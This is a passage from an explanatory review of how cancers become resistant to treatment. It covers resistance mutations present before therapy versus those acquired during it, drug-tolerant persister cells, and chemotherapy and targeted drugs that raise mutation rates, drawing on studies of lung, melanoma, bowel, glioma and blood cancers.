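*Acquired RAS or EGFR mutations and duration of response to EGFR blockade* compares RAS mutations with mutations in the part of EGFR where anti-EGFR antibodies attach. In tumour samples taken before treatment, the researchers found RAS mutations in small subclones but did not find the EGFR mutations. During treatment, RAS mutations appeared in the blood earlier than the EGFR mutations. Patients whose tumours shrank more and stayed under control for longer were more likely to develop the EGFR mutations.

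This is good evidence that resistance from the RAS mutations existed before treatment. The later relapses would fit EGFR mutations that arose during treatment. They would also fit EGFR mutations that were already present, but in so few cells that the samples missed them and the cells took longer to multiply.

### Following individual lines of cells

In the laboratory, researchers can label cells before treatment and see which ones survive. They insert a short, distinctive stretch of DNA, called a barcode, into each cell, and the cell's descendants inherit it. Once the labelled cells have multiplied, the researchers divide them among several dishes so that each dish contains relatives of the same original cells. They then treat all the dishes with the drug and read the barcodes of the cells that grow back.

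If resistance existed before the cells were split among dishes, the same barcodes should survive in each dish, whereas resistance that arises by chance during treatment should leave different ones. Suppose there are a million equally common barcodes, and a hundred survive in each of two dishes. Chance alone would produce a shared barcode in only about one in a hundred such pairs of dishes, so even a few shared barcodes are strong evidence that the cells carrying them had something in common before treatment.

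*Studying clonal dynamics in response to cancer therapy using high-complexity barcoding* (Bhang et al., 2015) used this method to track lung cancer and chronic myeloid leukaemia cells under targeted drugs. It found that most of the resistant lines came from small populations that existed before treatment. This is strong evidence for those cell lines, but cells grown in a laboratory for years may have accumulated more resistant variants than a young tumour has, or different ones.

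A shared barcode also does not prove that the original cells already had a resistance mutation. A line of cancer cells might inherit a tendency to survive the first weeks of a drug, and only later acquire the mutation that lets it grow. Luria and Delbrück had considered a similar possibility for bacteria, that some families inherit a better chance of surviving a virus but become fully resistant only after contact with it. Researchers would need to look for the mutation in cells collected before treatment to tell whether it was already present or arose later.

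Hata and colleagues (2016) found that the same resistance mutation can be present before treatment or arise during it. In *Tumor cells can follow distinct evolutionary paths to become resistant to epidermal growth factor receptor inhibition*, they treated lung cancer cells that depend on a mutated form of EGFR with a drug that blocks it. Some resistant clones appeared early and came from cells that already carried another EGFR mutation, T790M, which protects cells from the drug. Others appeared much later and came from cells that initially lacked T790M, survived in a drug-tolerant state, and acquired the mutation during treatment.

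The cells' origin affected how they responded to the next drug. The late clones were less likely to die when Hata and colleagues gave them a newer drug designed to work despite T790M. A test for the mutation would have given the same result in both groups and missed a difference that mattered for treatment.

Recent work still recognises that resistant cells may be present before treatment or arise after it begins. Mubin and colleagues write that T790M, and the T315I mutation that protects leukaemia cells from imatinib, may be present at low frequency before treatment and expand under the drug. Persi and colleagues cite studies of patients with breast cancer in which resistance mutations appeared to arise after targeted treatment given before surgery. Their comparison of samples from before and after treatment does not distinguish between the two origins. *On the patterns of genetic intra-tumor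 heterogeneity before and after treatment* (2025) models a cancer in which resistance arises before treatment, and follows the resistant cells as the sensitive ones decline. Because that part of the model assumes pre-existing resistance, a good match with a patient's data would not by itself show that no resistance arose later.

### Why a relapse does not reveal its origin

The timing of a relapse is hard to use as evidence of whether resistant cells were present before treatment. Cells that were there from the start have had longer to multiply, but doctors rarely know how many resistant cells there were or how fast they grew. Suppose a scan shows a relapse when there are a billion resistant cells. In each of the following invented cases, that happens on day 300 of treatment.

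| Resistant cells when treatment starts | First resistant cell | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | before treatment | 15 days |
| 1 | before treatment | 10 days |
| 0 | day 100 of treatment | 6.7 days |

The scans could look alike in all three patients, and at relapse a biopsy could find the same mutation in nearly every cell.

A resistance mutation in a sample taken before treatment shows that at least some resistance was already present, but a negative test is only weak evidence against very rare resistant cells. Tomasetti and colleagues estimate that if a gut tumour 2 centimetres across contains resistant cells, they make up only about one in 100 million, or roughly 20 cells in the whole tumour. Even if those cells were evenly scattered and the test never made a mistake, a doctor would need to examine about 300 million cells, or a seventh of the tumour, to have a 95 per cent chance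 of including one. Related cells tend to stay near each other, so a real biopsy would probably have a worse chance.

*Modeling the subclonal evolution of cancer cell populations* describes the same problem in simulated tumours. Most subclones each made up less than 10 per cent of a tumour's cells, and many had resistance mutations but were too small for the usual methods to detect. The melanoma patient's negative first sample and his relapse at week 23 are therefore compatible with resistant cells being present before treatment or arising during it.

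### What each origin means for treatment

If resistant cells are already present, changing the dose or timing of the same drug cannot prevent resistance from arising, although it may affect how fast those cells multiply. Doctors then have more reason to use a second drug from the start, because a cell that resists one drug may still be sensitive to the other. Waiting for a relapse before adding the second drug gives the resistant cells time to multiply and acquire further mutations. Finding the cancer earlier should also help, because a smaller tumour is less likely to contain resistant cells.

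If no resistant cells are present when treatment begins, the treatment can affect whether any appear. According to *Evolution of Resistance to Targeted Anti-Cancer Therapies during Continuous and Pulsed Administration*, the number of new resistant cells is proportional to the number of times sensitive cells divide during treatment. A drug that stops division, or kills the sensitive cells quickly, leaves fewer chances for a resistance mutation to arise.

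A tumour of *N* cells with nine deaths for every ten divisions has gone through about 10*N* divisions by the time treatment starts. If the drug then makes sensitive cells die twice as often as they divide, they will divide only about *N* more times before dying out. At a constant mutation rate, acquired resistance would then be about a tenth as likely as pre-existing resistance, provided both chances are small. With a weaker drug, under which deaths exceed divisions by only 10 per cent, the cells will divide about 10*N* times during treatment, and the two kinds of resistance would be about equally likely.

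This agrees with earlier models that Abbott and Michor review, in which resistance develops mainly before treatment. Those models leave out cells that survive a drug for a long time without being resistant, and drugs that raise the mutation rate. Either could make acquired resistance more common than calculated.

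## How do some cells survive a drug without a resistance mutation?

In the lung cancer experiment by Hata and colleagues, the late-appearing clones came from cells that survived for weeks before acquiring a resistance mutation. Biologists call such cells persisters, a name borrowed from the study of bacteria. An antibiotic often leaves a few dormant bacteria alive. *Mechanisms of Acquired Resistance and Tolerance to EGFR Targeted Therapy* explains that these bacteria grow again once the antibiotic is gone, and that their descendants are as sensitive to it as the original population.

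Researchers can distinguish persisters from resistant cells by growing them with the drug and then without it. Most persisters survive the drug without multiplying, and their descendants become sensitive again after growing without it. Cells with a resistance mutation multiply in the presence of the drug and pass the mutation on, so their descendants stay resistant.

The review *Drug resistance in glioblastoma* suggests that growth under treatment may distinguish resistant cells from persisters, which survive without a resistance mutation. But some persisters do divide, so growth alone is not enough to tell them apart. Another test is whether the surviving cells become sensitive to the drug again after treatment stops, which works only if researchers follow those cells' own descendants. In a mixed tumour, sensitive cells may outgrow resistant ones once treatment stops, and the tumour would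 then respond to the drug again even though no cell had changed.

### Persisters in lung cancer cells

Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *A chromatin-mediated reversible drug tolerant state in cancer cell subpopulations*, described persisters in PC9, a line of lung cancer cells that depend on a mutated form of EGFR. They treated the cells for nine days with erlotinib, which blocks EGFR, at about 100 times the concentration that kills half of them. About 0.3 per cent survived, and most of the survivors were not dividing. Between 0.3 and 5 per cent of cells survived in other lines of lung, skin, bowel, breast and stomach cancer, each treated with a drug that normally kills it.

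When Sharma and colleagues removed the drug, the persisters began to grow and were sensitive again within nine doublings. About a fifth of the persisters kept in the drug eventually started dividing, and their colonies could grow in it indefinitely. These "expanded persisters" also became sensitive again once the drug was removed, but this took about 90 doublings.

Mutation is an unlikely explanation for so many survivors. Sharma and colleagues grew new populations from single PC9 cells, and these produced persisters about as often as the original population. If such a population had doubled 20 times, to about a million cells, a resistance mutation would have to arise in about one new cell in 7,000 for 0.3 per cent of the cells to carry it. That is roughly 150,000 times as often as a typical change to one letter of DNA. The expanded persisters also lacked T790M and extra copies of the MET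 gene, two common causes of resistance to these drugs. EGFR was still blocked inside the cells, so they were not surviving by pumping the drug out.

The percentage of cells that survive depends on the conditions. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, repeated the first step with the same cell line and the same dose of erlotinib. About 6 per cent of the cells survived, 20 times as many as in the original experiment, and they kept multiplying. But killing half of this laboratory's cells took about 18 times as much erlotinib as in the original experiment, so the same dose was a weaker treatment. At ten times that dose, about 1 per cent survived. The replication ended there, without testing how the cells survived. Haven, Heilig and colleagues (2016), who set out the plan for this replication in *Registered report*,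 reported that other groups had already produced persisters from PC9 cells.

At 0.3 per cent, a patient's tumour of a billion cells would have three million persisters. By comparison, Tomasetti and colleagues estimated that a small gut tumour with pre-existing resistance has only about 20 resistant cells.

### Melanoma cells that are primed before treatment

In *Rare cell variability and drug-induced reprogramming as a mode of cancer drug resistance*, Shaffer, Dunagin and colleagues (2017) used Luria and Delbrück's method to test whether melanoma cells inherit their ability to survive vemurafenib. They grew separate cultures from single cells to about a million cells each, added the drug and counted the resistant colonies. Inherited resistance occasionally produces a culture with a very large number of colonies, but none appeared in two runs of 43 and 29 cultures. Simulations of inherited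 resistance rarely gave such even counts (p = 0.0005 and 0.0012). The researchers also sequenced 119 cancer-related genes in two resistant subclones and found no new mutations.

The researchers then looked for differences between cells before treatment. Between one cell in 500 and one in 50 had very high activity in a gene typical of resistant cells. One such gene makes the surface protein EGFR, so the researchers could pick out living cells that had a lot of it. After three weeks in vemurafenib, these cells formed about eight times as many resistant colonies as a mixed sample.

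This advantage did not last without the drug. In another experiment, cells with high EGFR formed about 13 times as many colonies as the mixed sample when vemurafenib treatment began at once, though that figure varied widely between repeats. When the cells first grew for a week without the drug, the ratio was only 1.2. A cell therefore stays primed to survive for only a short time, and whether it lives depends partly on when treatment begins.

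The drug then turned this temporary state into a lasting one. Shaffer and colleagues identified 1,456 genes that are more active in fully resistant cells. Before treatment, only 72 of these genes were near their resistant level in primed cells. The number rose to 600 after a week in vemurafenib and 966 after four weeks. Once the cells were fully resistant, pausing the drug no longer restored their sensitivity to it.

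Shaffer and colleagues did not consider the primed cells dormant persisters, because they had filmed cells that divided normally before treatment and then founded resistant colonies. The table shows how each kind of cell does on the two tests.

| Cells | Do they multiply under the drug? | Do their descendants regain sensitivity without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a resistance mutation | Yes | Not normally |
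| Persisters in Sharma and colleagues | Mostly not | Yes, within 9 doublings |
| Expanded persisters in Sharma and colleagues | Yes | Yes, after about 90 doublings |
| Resistant melanoma colonies in Shaffer and colleagues | Yes | Not in the breaks tested |

The melanoma colonies would count as resistant by both tests, although the researchers found no mutation to explain their resistance. A cell can thus pass on resistance without a change in its DNA sequence, and persisters differ from resistant cells partly in how long the state lasts.

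### Are persisters selected or induced?

A drug could select persisters by killing every cell that is not already in a protected state, or induce them by pushing ordinary cells into that state. DNA barcodes can show whether particular families of cells are more likely to survive.

Suppose a tumour contains 1,000 barcodes, each carried by 1,000 cells, and a drug kills 99 per cent of the cells. If every cell has the same chance of survival, about ten cells with each barcode will survive, and almost certainly no barcode will disappear. If survival is instead a fixed trait of certain families of cells, only about ten barcodes will remain.

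In *Colorectal cancer cells enter a diapause-like DTP state to survive chemotherapy*, Rehman, Haynes and colleagues (2021) used barcodes in models grown from patients' bowel tumours. They found that the tumours kept their full variety of barcodes when they entered the persister state and when they grew back after treatment. The data fitted a mathematical model in which every cancer cell could become a persister.

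This is strong evidence against a fixed group of persister families in these tumours, but it does not show that all the cells were in the same state when treatment began. If cells move in and out of a primed state within days, as the melanoma cells did, the primed cells at any moment will carry many different barcodes. The drug could then kill every unprimed cell and still leave survivors with nearly every barcode.

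Oren, Tsabar and colleagues (2021), in *Cycling cancer persister cells arise from lineages with distinct programs*, found that a persister's ancestry matters for what it does next. They treated PC9 cells with osimertinib, a newer EGFR drug, and used barcodes to track each cell's ancestry, divisions and gene activity. Most persisters stayed dormant, but a rare group began dividing early in treatment. The dividing and dormant persisters came from different families of cells that existed before treatment. Relatives must therefore have shared something that affected whether they divided.

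Another study, *Differentiation-state plasticity is a targetable resistance mechanism in basal-like breast cancer*, found little sign that two kinds of targeted drug selected existing subpopulations of cells. It reports that persisters formed under both kinds because cells changed state.

Both selection and induction appear to occur, in proportions that probably depend on the cancer and the drug. Vemurafenib, for example, selected melanoma cells that were already primed to survive it, then induced further changes in them. *Cancer Heterogeneity and Cancer Cell Plasticity* (Hu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two processes as reinforcing each other, because existing differences between cells affect which states a cell can reach, and changes of state create new differences.

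Selection changes later generations only if they inherit the selected trait. If persisters return to normal within nine doublings, a tumour that regrows after treatment could have nearly the same mix of cells as before, and the drug could work again. A state that lasts for 90 doublings leaves the tumour different for much longer. Persisters can also acquire a resistance mutation while they survive, which would be permanent.

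### How the persister state protects cells

**Slowed division.** Chemotherapy mainly poisons dividing cells, so a cell that stops dividing may survive it. This may be why lung cancer cells that survived an EGFR drug were also less sensitive to cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug. In *Adaptive resistance of melanoma cells to RAF inhibition*, researchers filmed melanoma cells for their first few days in vemurafenib. Some died, some stopped dividing and some kept dividing slowly. After nine days without the drug, the slow dividers had produced a population that again showed all three responses to the drug.

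Slow division alone does not explain survival, however. Sharma and colleagues briefly treated PC9 cells, then sorted them by whether they carried CD133, a surface protein found on all persisters. Both groups had stopped dividing, but only the cells with CD133 had the chemical changes that accompany drug tolerance.

**Altered chromatin.** DNA in the cell nucleus is wound around proteins called histones, and together they form chromatin. Chemical tags on the histones help determine which genes the cell can use. Cells can often copy a pattern of tags when they divide, but enzymes can also remove the tags, so the pattern can last for many generations and still be reversible.

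Persisters in the PC9 line had more of the enzyme KDM5A, which removes one kind of tag, and fewer of those tags. When Sharma and colleagues reduced KDM5A, cells grew normally without the drug, but far fewer survived it. They traced part of the cause to a growth signal that cells receive through a protein, the IGF-1 receptor. Adding the hormone that activates this receptor produced more persisters, and blocking the receptor lowered KDM5A and prevented persisters from forming.

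Shaffer and colleagues compared which stretches of DNA were open for use in the primed and ordinary melanoma cells. Before treatment, the two groups differed at only 33 sites. After four weeks of vemurafenib, 1,787 sites had closed and 9,143 had opened, so most of the change came after treatment began.

**Changed metabolism.** Rehman and colleagues compared bowel cancer persisters with embryos in diapause, a pause in early development that some animals' embryos enter when conditions are poor. Miguel Ramalho-Santos, one of those colleagues, says in Sinai Health's *New study looks at how colorectal cancer cells ‘evade’ chemotherapy* that the cancer cells' metabolism slows and they come to depend on autophagy, breaking down their own parts for reuse.

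Oren and colleagues found that persisters that divide rely more on burning fatty acids than dormant ones do, and have stronger defences against oxidation (chemical damage from reactive forms of oxygen). Interfering with either change altered the share of persisters that divided. Persisters in the same dish may therefore have different metabolisms, so a treatment aimed at the dormant ones could miss those most likely to restart growth.

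A cancer cell may switch cell type, losing features of the tissue it came from and depending less on the signal that the drug blocks. The slowly dividing melanoma cells in the filming experiment lost features of pigment cells and activated genes typical of the neural crest, the embryonic tissue from which pigment cells develop. Shaffer and colleagues saw a similar sequence in cells treated with vemurafenib. The cells first lost the activity of SOX10, a protein that helps maintain their identity as pigment cells, and then activated new signalling pathways.

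### Weaknesses of persisters

The changes that protect persisters can make them depend on something other cells don't need. Sharma and colleagues tested 13 compounds alongside erlotinib, and five almost eliminated the colonies of expanded persisters. Four of these block histone deacetylases, enzymes that remove another kind of histone tag, and the fifth blocks the IGF-1 receptor. None of the five had much effect on PC9 cells when used alone.

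One of the histone drugs, given for nine days before erlotinib and then withdrawn, did not prevent the colonies. If ordinary cells keep turning into persisters, clearing out the existing ones beforehand will not help for long, and the drugs have to be present together.

A few colonies still grew after several weeks of erlotinib combined with the IGF-1 receptor drug. These had the T790M mutation and lacked the persisters' altered chromatin, so the combination had blocked reversible survival without preventing resistance by mutation.

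*Drug-tolerant persister cancer cells are vulnerable to GPX4 inhibition* (Hangauer et al., 2017) described a different weakness in persisters from several cancers, which depended on the enzyme GPX4 much more than the cells they came from. GPX4 repairs oxidised fats in cell membranes. Without it, the damage can spread until the cell dies, in a process called ferroptosis. Blocking GPX4 killed persisters selectively in the laboratory. Removing the GPX4 gene from cancer cells also prevented relapse in mice, but that test did not use a drug to block the enzyme. A drug for patients would have to block GPX4 in persisters without doing too much harm to healthy cells that also need it.

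Blocking autophagy may make bowel cancer persisters vulnerable to chemotherapy. According to Medical Xpress' *Cancer cells hibernate like bears to evade harsh chemotherapy* (2021), these cells did not survive chemotherapy when researchers added a molecule that blocks autophagy.

These findings have been slow to reach patients. Harvard Gazette's *Treatment resistance in some cancer cells may be reversible* (2010) reported that Sharma's group had started a clinical trial combining erlotinib with a drug that alters chromatin. Sixteen years later, Mubin and colleagues still classify treatments that target chromatin and changes of cell state as emerging.

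Researchers are also still looking for candidate drugs. In *Longitudinal pharmacogenomic analysis of refractory lung cancer*, Yu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) identified a group of lung cancer cells, marked by activity of the growth gene MYC, that persisted similarly to drug-tolerant cells. Based on a laboratory screen, they suggested adding barasertib, which interferes with cell division, to an EGFR drug and a third compound. They have not yet shown that this combination helps patients.

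### Evidence from patients

Cell lines provide the best evidence that the persister state is reversible, because researchers can isolate the survivors, remove the drug and test their descendants. Researchers can also remove a single enzyme and see whether fewer cells survive. But a constant high dose in a dish is unlike treatment in a patient, where the drug's concentration varies and surrounding tissue may help cells survive. The difference between 0.3 and 6 per cent survival in the same cell line shows how much the results can depend on the set-up.

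The most relevant human samples come from tumours that have shrunk under treatment but have not yet grown back. Oren and colleagues found that such residual tumours, after several targeted therapies, had switched on the same groups of genes as dividing persisters in the laboratory. The melanoma filming study compared samples from the same patients before and during treatment, and found the shift away from pigment-cell features in their tumours too.

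These comparisons show that cells in patients can enter similar states, but not how they got there. A gene may be more active in a residual tumour because the surviving cells switched it on or because the drug killed the cells in which it was less active. A biopsy destroys the cells it examines, so doctors cannot see whether those cells would have become sensitive again or caused the relapse.

Yu and colleagues analysed 73 samples collected over time from 34 patients. They defined drug-tolerant cells from a cell line treated for three days, then estimated how common similar cells were in the patients. Most of the samples came from fluid around the lungs of people with advanced or treatment-resistant cancer, so the study provides little evidence about drug-tolerant cells in tumours that are responding well.

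Some patients respond to the same drug twice. Sharma and colleagues cite people with lung cancer who relapsed on an EGFR drug, took a break and then responded to it again. *Cell death-based treatments of melanoma* describes a trial in which some patients with BRAF-mutant melanoma responded again to a pair of targeted drugs after a break. Either reversible tolerance or sensitive cells outgrowing resistant ones during the break would explain these second responses.

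There is fairly good evidence that human tumours contain persister-like cells, but weaker evidence that these cells cause relapses. Researchers could get stronger evidence by sampling the same tumour before treatment, at its smallest and at relapse, then using the mutations in individual cells to trace which survivors the returning cancer came from.

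## Can treatment cause the mutations that defeat it?

In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, some lung cancer cells acquired the T790M mutation after weeks of exposure to the drug. The mutation may have arisen by chance at the ordinary rate, or the treatment may have made it more likely.

Treatment can leave a patient with more mutant cells in three ways. Some drugs damage DNA, and cells make errors copying the damaged stretches. Some put cells under stress, and the cells respond by copying or repairing their DNA less accurately. Any effective drug can also kill the cells around an existing mutant, which makes the mutant more common without causing any mutations. Researchers can sometimes tell which of these happened, because each kind of damage tends to change particular letters of DNA.

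### How temozolomide produces heavily mutated tumours

Temozolomide is a chemotherapy drug for gliomas, a group of brain tumours. It attaches small chemical groups called methyl groups to DNA. According to the review *The Temozolomide Mutational Signature*, about 5 per cent of the damage is at one position on the DNA base G, and that 5 per cent causes most of the mutations.

G normally pairs with C, and A with T, but a G with this methyl group tends to pair with T when the cell copies its DNA. The result depends on two repair systems.

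1. An enzyme called MGMT can remove the methyl group before the cell copies the DNA, which prevents the error. Many gliomas have switched off the MGMT gene.
2. If the altered G does pair with T, the proteins of the mismatch repair system, which corrects copying errors, cut out the T. The altered G is still there, so the cell inserts another T and the repair starts again. *Novel Strategies for Improved Treatment of O6-Methylguanine-DNA Methyltransferase Promoter-Methylated Glioma* describes how these futile cycles eventually break both strands of the DNA and kill the cell.
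3. A cell that has lost mismatch repair leaves the wrong pair in place and survives. The next time it copies its DNA, the T pairs with an A, so one daughter cell has an A–T pair where there used to be a G–C pair.

Temozolomide therefore favours cells without mismatch repair and adds mutations to them with each further dose. Losing mismatch repair alone does not seem to cause this build-up of mutations. In a mouse study, *Mismatch repair deficiency drives malignant progression and alters the tumor immune microenvironment*, gliomas that lacked the repair genes *Msh2* or *Msh6* resisted temozolomide but did not have unusually many mutations.

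Johnson, Mazor and colleagues (2014), in *Mutational Analysis Reveals the Origin and Therapy-Driven Evolution of Recurrent Glioma*, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 23 low-grade gliomas and of the tumours that grew back in the same patients. In six of the ten patients who had taken temozolomide, the returned tumour had between 31.9 and 90.9 mutations per million letters of DNA, compared with 0.2 to 4.5 in the original tumours and most of the other recurrences. About 97 per cent of the mutations in these six tumours were of the type that temozolomide causes. All six had also acquired mutations in mismatch repair genes that sequencing had not detected in the original tumours.

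All six had become glioblastomas, the most aggressive grade of glioma. In each one, mutations of the temozolomide type had altered genes in two signalling pathways that help control growth. One patient's first recurrence contained a region with such a mutation in the growth gene *MTOR*, next to a region without it. The second recurrence, further away in the brain, grew from the cells with the mutation.

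This is strong evidence that temozolomide caused mutations that helped these tumours grow, but it does not show that the drug makes glioblastoma more likely overall. Only ten patients took it, treatment was not randomized, and some gliomas without the extra mutations also became glioblastomas.

Touat, Li and colleagues (2020) studied the same process in *Mechanisms and therapeutic implications of hypermutation in gliomas*, using 10,200 tumours by the Broad Institute's count. Co-author David Reardon says in Neuroscience News' *How ‘hypermutated’ malignant brain tumors escape chemotherapy and immunotherapy* that the longer patients had taken temozolomide, the more likely their tumours were to be heavily mutated. The study found no such link with lomustine, another chemotherapy drug.

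Heavy mutation is much less common when the first tumour is already a glioblastoma. The review *Recurrent Glioblastoma* reports that it generally occurs in under 10 per cent of recurrences. As expected from the mechanism, it was more common in tumours with MGMT switched off (23 per cent) than in the others (5.6 per cent). In *The evolutionary pattern of mutations in glioblastoma reveals therapy-mediated selection*, only one of 18 patients who had treatment beyond surgery developed a heavily mutated recurrence, and these patients' recurrent tumours tended to have fewer mutations than the originals.

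### Chemotherapy and healthy blood cells

Platinum drugs such as cisplatin leave a different pattern. They mostly link two neighbouring letters on the same strand of DNA, usually two Gs or an A and a G. When a cell copies past such a link, it may get one letter or two neighbouring letters wrong.

In *The evolution of hematopoietic cells under cancer therapy*, Pich, Cortes-Bullich and colleagues (2021) found the platinum pattern in acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, in people who had taken these drugs for an earlier cancer. The drugs had therefore mutated blood cells that were not yet cancerous. Each exposed cell acquires its own set of mutations, so ordinary sequencing of a mixed sample detects them only if the descendants of one exposed cell make up much of the sample, which is true of a leukaemia but often not of healthy blood.

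Researchers can avoid this problem by growing a separate colony from each blood cell and sequencing the colonies. *Clonal evolution of hematopoietic stem cells after autologous stem cell transplantation* (2025) did this with 1,276 colonies from six healthy donors and ten patients treated for myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells. Melphalan had added many mutations with a recognisable pattern, but the other chemotherapy drugs had added few.

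*The long-term effects of chemotherapy on normal blood cells* (2025) covers a wider range of treatments in 23 people aged 3 to 80. Some drugs had added many mutations, and the effect depended on the drug and the type of blood cell. In both studies, the patients' blood resembled that of older people, in whom a few large clones often produce much of the blood. Chemotherapy can cause this change without adding mutations if some clones survive it better than others.

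The same distinction matters for therapy-related leukaemia, which usually appears one to five years after chemotherapy or radiotherapy. About 30 per cent of patients with therapy-related acute myeloid leukaemia have a mutation in *TP53*, a gene whose protein stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing, or kills them. Because these treatments damage DNA, researchers suspected them of causing the mutations.

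According to *TP53 Mutations in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, Wong and colleagues (2015) concluded that standard chemotherapy does not directly produce the *TP53* mutations. In their model, under 0.7 per cent of blood-forming cells acquire the mutation with age, resist chemotherapy and multiply afterwards. *TP53 Alterations in Myelodysplastic Syndromes and Acute Myeloid Leukemia* also cites patients who had cells with the leukaemia's *TP53* mutation before their earlier cancer was treated.

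Selection could quickly make such cells common. Suppose one blood-forming cell in 1,000 has the mutation, and each course of chemotherapy kills 90 per cent of the ordinary cells but only half of the mutants. The ratio of mutant to ordinary cells rises fivefold with each course. If the survivors multiply equally fast between courses, mutants make up 38 per cent of the cells after four courses, even though no new mutations have occurred.

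The pattern of mutations also favours Wong and colleagues' explanation. *TP53 mutation characteristics in therapy-related myelodysplastic syndromes and acute myeloid leukemia* (2015) examined 108 patients with therapy-related disease. *TP53* mutations were more frequent in these patients than in those whose disease was not therapy-related, but the types of mutation and their positions in the gene did not differ. If drugs had caused most of the mutations, the drugs should have left their own patterns.

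A leukaemia can nevertheless contain both a *TP53* mutation from before treatment and hundreds of mutations from a platinum drug. A cell that already has the *TP53* mutation survives the drug, acquires the other mutations as passengers and passes them all on to its descendants. Finding a drug's mutation pattern in a cancer therefore shows that an ancestor of the cancer was exposed to the drug, but not that the drug caused the mutation responsible for the disease.

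### Mutation under targeted drugs

Targeted drugs may make cancer cells mutate faster, even though they do not attack DNA directly. In 2019 Russo and colleagues reported that bowel cancer cells treated with such drugs reduced two kinds of accurate DNA repair, including mismatch repair. *Switching off DNA repair* (Fahrer, 2020) describes how the cells also made more of the enzymes that often make errors when copying DNA. Short repeated stretches of their DNA, which cells easily miscopy, became unstable. The review *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Therapy Resistance* reports that samples of cancer remaining in patients after treatment also had less of the mismatch repair proteins.

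These findings suggest a higher mutation rate but do not measure it. Russo, Pompei and colleagues (2022) measured the rate in *A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate* by adapting Luria and Delbrück's method to persisters, the cells that survive a drug without a resistance mutation. They grew bowel cancer cells in 1,920 small wells until each held 10,000 to 20,000 cells, and then added the drugs.

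A few wells had resistant colonies within four weeks, which Russo and colleagues attributed to mutations from before treatment. Most wells had only persisters left. Some of these wells produced resistant colonies after ten weeks or more, and simulations suggested that colonies this late were unlikely to come from cells that were resistant from the start. Russo and colleagues used the share of wells with early and late colonies, and how fast the cells divided and died, to calculate that persisters became resistant at 7 to 50 times the rate of untreated cells.

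This rate is per cell per day. Only 0.2 to 2.5 per cent of the persisters were slowly dividing, so the increase per division would be larger still. At the untreated rate, the cells in a single well would typically have taken more than 100 weeks to produce a resistant colony.

The method counts resistant colonies rather than changes in DNA, so it would also count cells that became resistant without a mutation, as the melanoma cells studied by Shaffer and colleagues apparently did. Russo and colleagues did find mutations or extra gene copies that can cause resistance in the late colonies they examined. But because the method also counts colonies with extra gene copies, the rate of single-letter DNA errors may not have risen by the same factor as the measured rate. They also found that blocking REV1, one of the error-prone DNA-copying proteins, delayed or prevented resistance in three cell lines,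 although they ran the experiment only once in each.

Isozaki, Sakhtemani and colleagues (2023), in *Therapy-induced APOBEC3A drives evolution of persistent cancer cells*, identified another source of mutations in lung cancer. The enzyme APOBEC3A alters the letter C in DNA, mostly where it follows a T, and the cell may then copy it as a T or a G. When the researchers treated 21 lung cancer cell lines with the appropriate targeted drug, APOBEC3A gene activity rose more than fourfold in 17 of them. In the lines they checked, it fell back once they removed the drug.

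To test whether the drug had simply favoured cells that already had many mutations of this kind, Isozaki and colleagues mixed 150 barcoded clones and treated them together. The surviving clones had not started with a larger share of these mutations than the clones that died out, and the ones that became resistant had gained more during treatment. Cells without the APOBEC3A gene acquired fewer mutations in treated mice, and in the laboratory they produced fewer resistant clones over 12 weeks.

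Part of that last result may reflect cell survival rather than mutation. When Isozaki and colleagues treated equal numbers of cells with and without the APOBEC3A gene, nearly all the survivors after four weeks had the gene. Removing it therefore left fewer persisters from which resistant clones could arise. The enzyme is also unlikely to have directly caused T790M or the other most common resistance mutations in these lung cancers, because they are not the kind of change it makes. One patient, however, had several resistance mutations that all fitted the enzyme's pattern.

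Among 24 patients whose lung cancers had become resistant, the share of mutations caused by APOBEC enzymes rose with time on treatment. This is consistent with mutation during treatment, but therapy does not always cause such mutations. *APOBEC3 mutagenesis drives therapy resistance in breast cancer* (2025) found signs of related enzymes in samples taken before treatment.

Blood tests from patients with bowel cancer are even harder to interpret. *Mechanisms of resistance to EGFR-targeted therapies in colorectal cancer* reports an average of 1.4 new passenger mutations in patients who received anti-EGFR drugs as their third treatment, against 0.4 in those who received them first. But the third-treatment patients had also had more previous therapy and more time to accumulate mutations, and the growth of a resistant clone would make passenger mutations it already carried easier to detect.

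### How much does a higher mutation rate matter?

A drug that makes cells mutate faster can still reduce the number of new mutants, because it leaves fewer cells to mutate. Suppose one cell in 1,000 survives, and the survivors divide as often as before but mutate ten times as often at each division. New mutants then arise at 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, of the earlier pace. The mutation rate would have to rise 1,000-fold to make up for the cells killed. Russo and colleagues measured an increase of 7 to 50 times, which would give 0.7 to 5 per cent of the earlier pace. They measured the mutation rate per day, so the increase already accounts for slower division.

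Those percentages compare treatment with no treatment. Measuring the effect of the extra mutation requires comparing the drug with another that kills just as many cells but leaves the mutation rate unchanged. The table shows this comparison for a resistance mutation that normally occurs once in a billion divisions. One cell in 1,000 survives, and the survivors divide every two days for a year while their total number stays constant. For simplicity, every new resistant cell is assumed to found a lasting line.

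| Cells in the tumour | Resistance before treatment | Resistance after a year, normal rate | Resistance after a year, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 69% | 94% |
| 10 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the largest tumour, resistant cells almost certainly exist before the first dose, so faster mutation makes no practical difference. In the tumour of a billion cells, it raises the chance of resistance from 69 to 94 per cent. So induced mutation can decide the outcome when no resistant cell exists at the start and the survivors last long enough to produce one. Most real persisters divide less often than every two days, so they would probably need more than a year to have this effect.

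Induced mutation matters more if a cell needs two separate mutations to survive, as it may when doctors give two drugs together. A tenfold increase in the mutation rate makes any particular pair of mutations about 100 times as likely.

Temozolomide can raise the number of mutations far more than tenfold. At 60 new mutations per million letters of DNA, a million surviving cells would include about 60 with a change at any given letter, if each cell had acquired its mutations independently. Johnson and colleagues concluded that future studies must weigh the drug's initial effect on low-grade gliomas against the risk that it causes new driver mutations.

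The calculation's reassuring result doesn't apply to healthy tissue, where enough cells must survive treatment to keep the patient alive. Someone cured of cancer in childhood may live for decades with mutations that chemotherapy caused in their blood cells.

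## What happened when lung cancer drugs were aimed at each resistance mutation?

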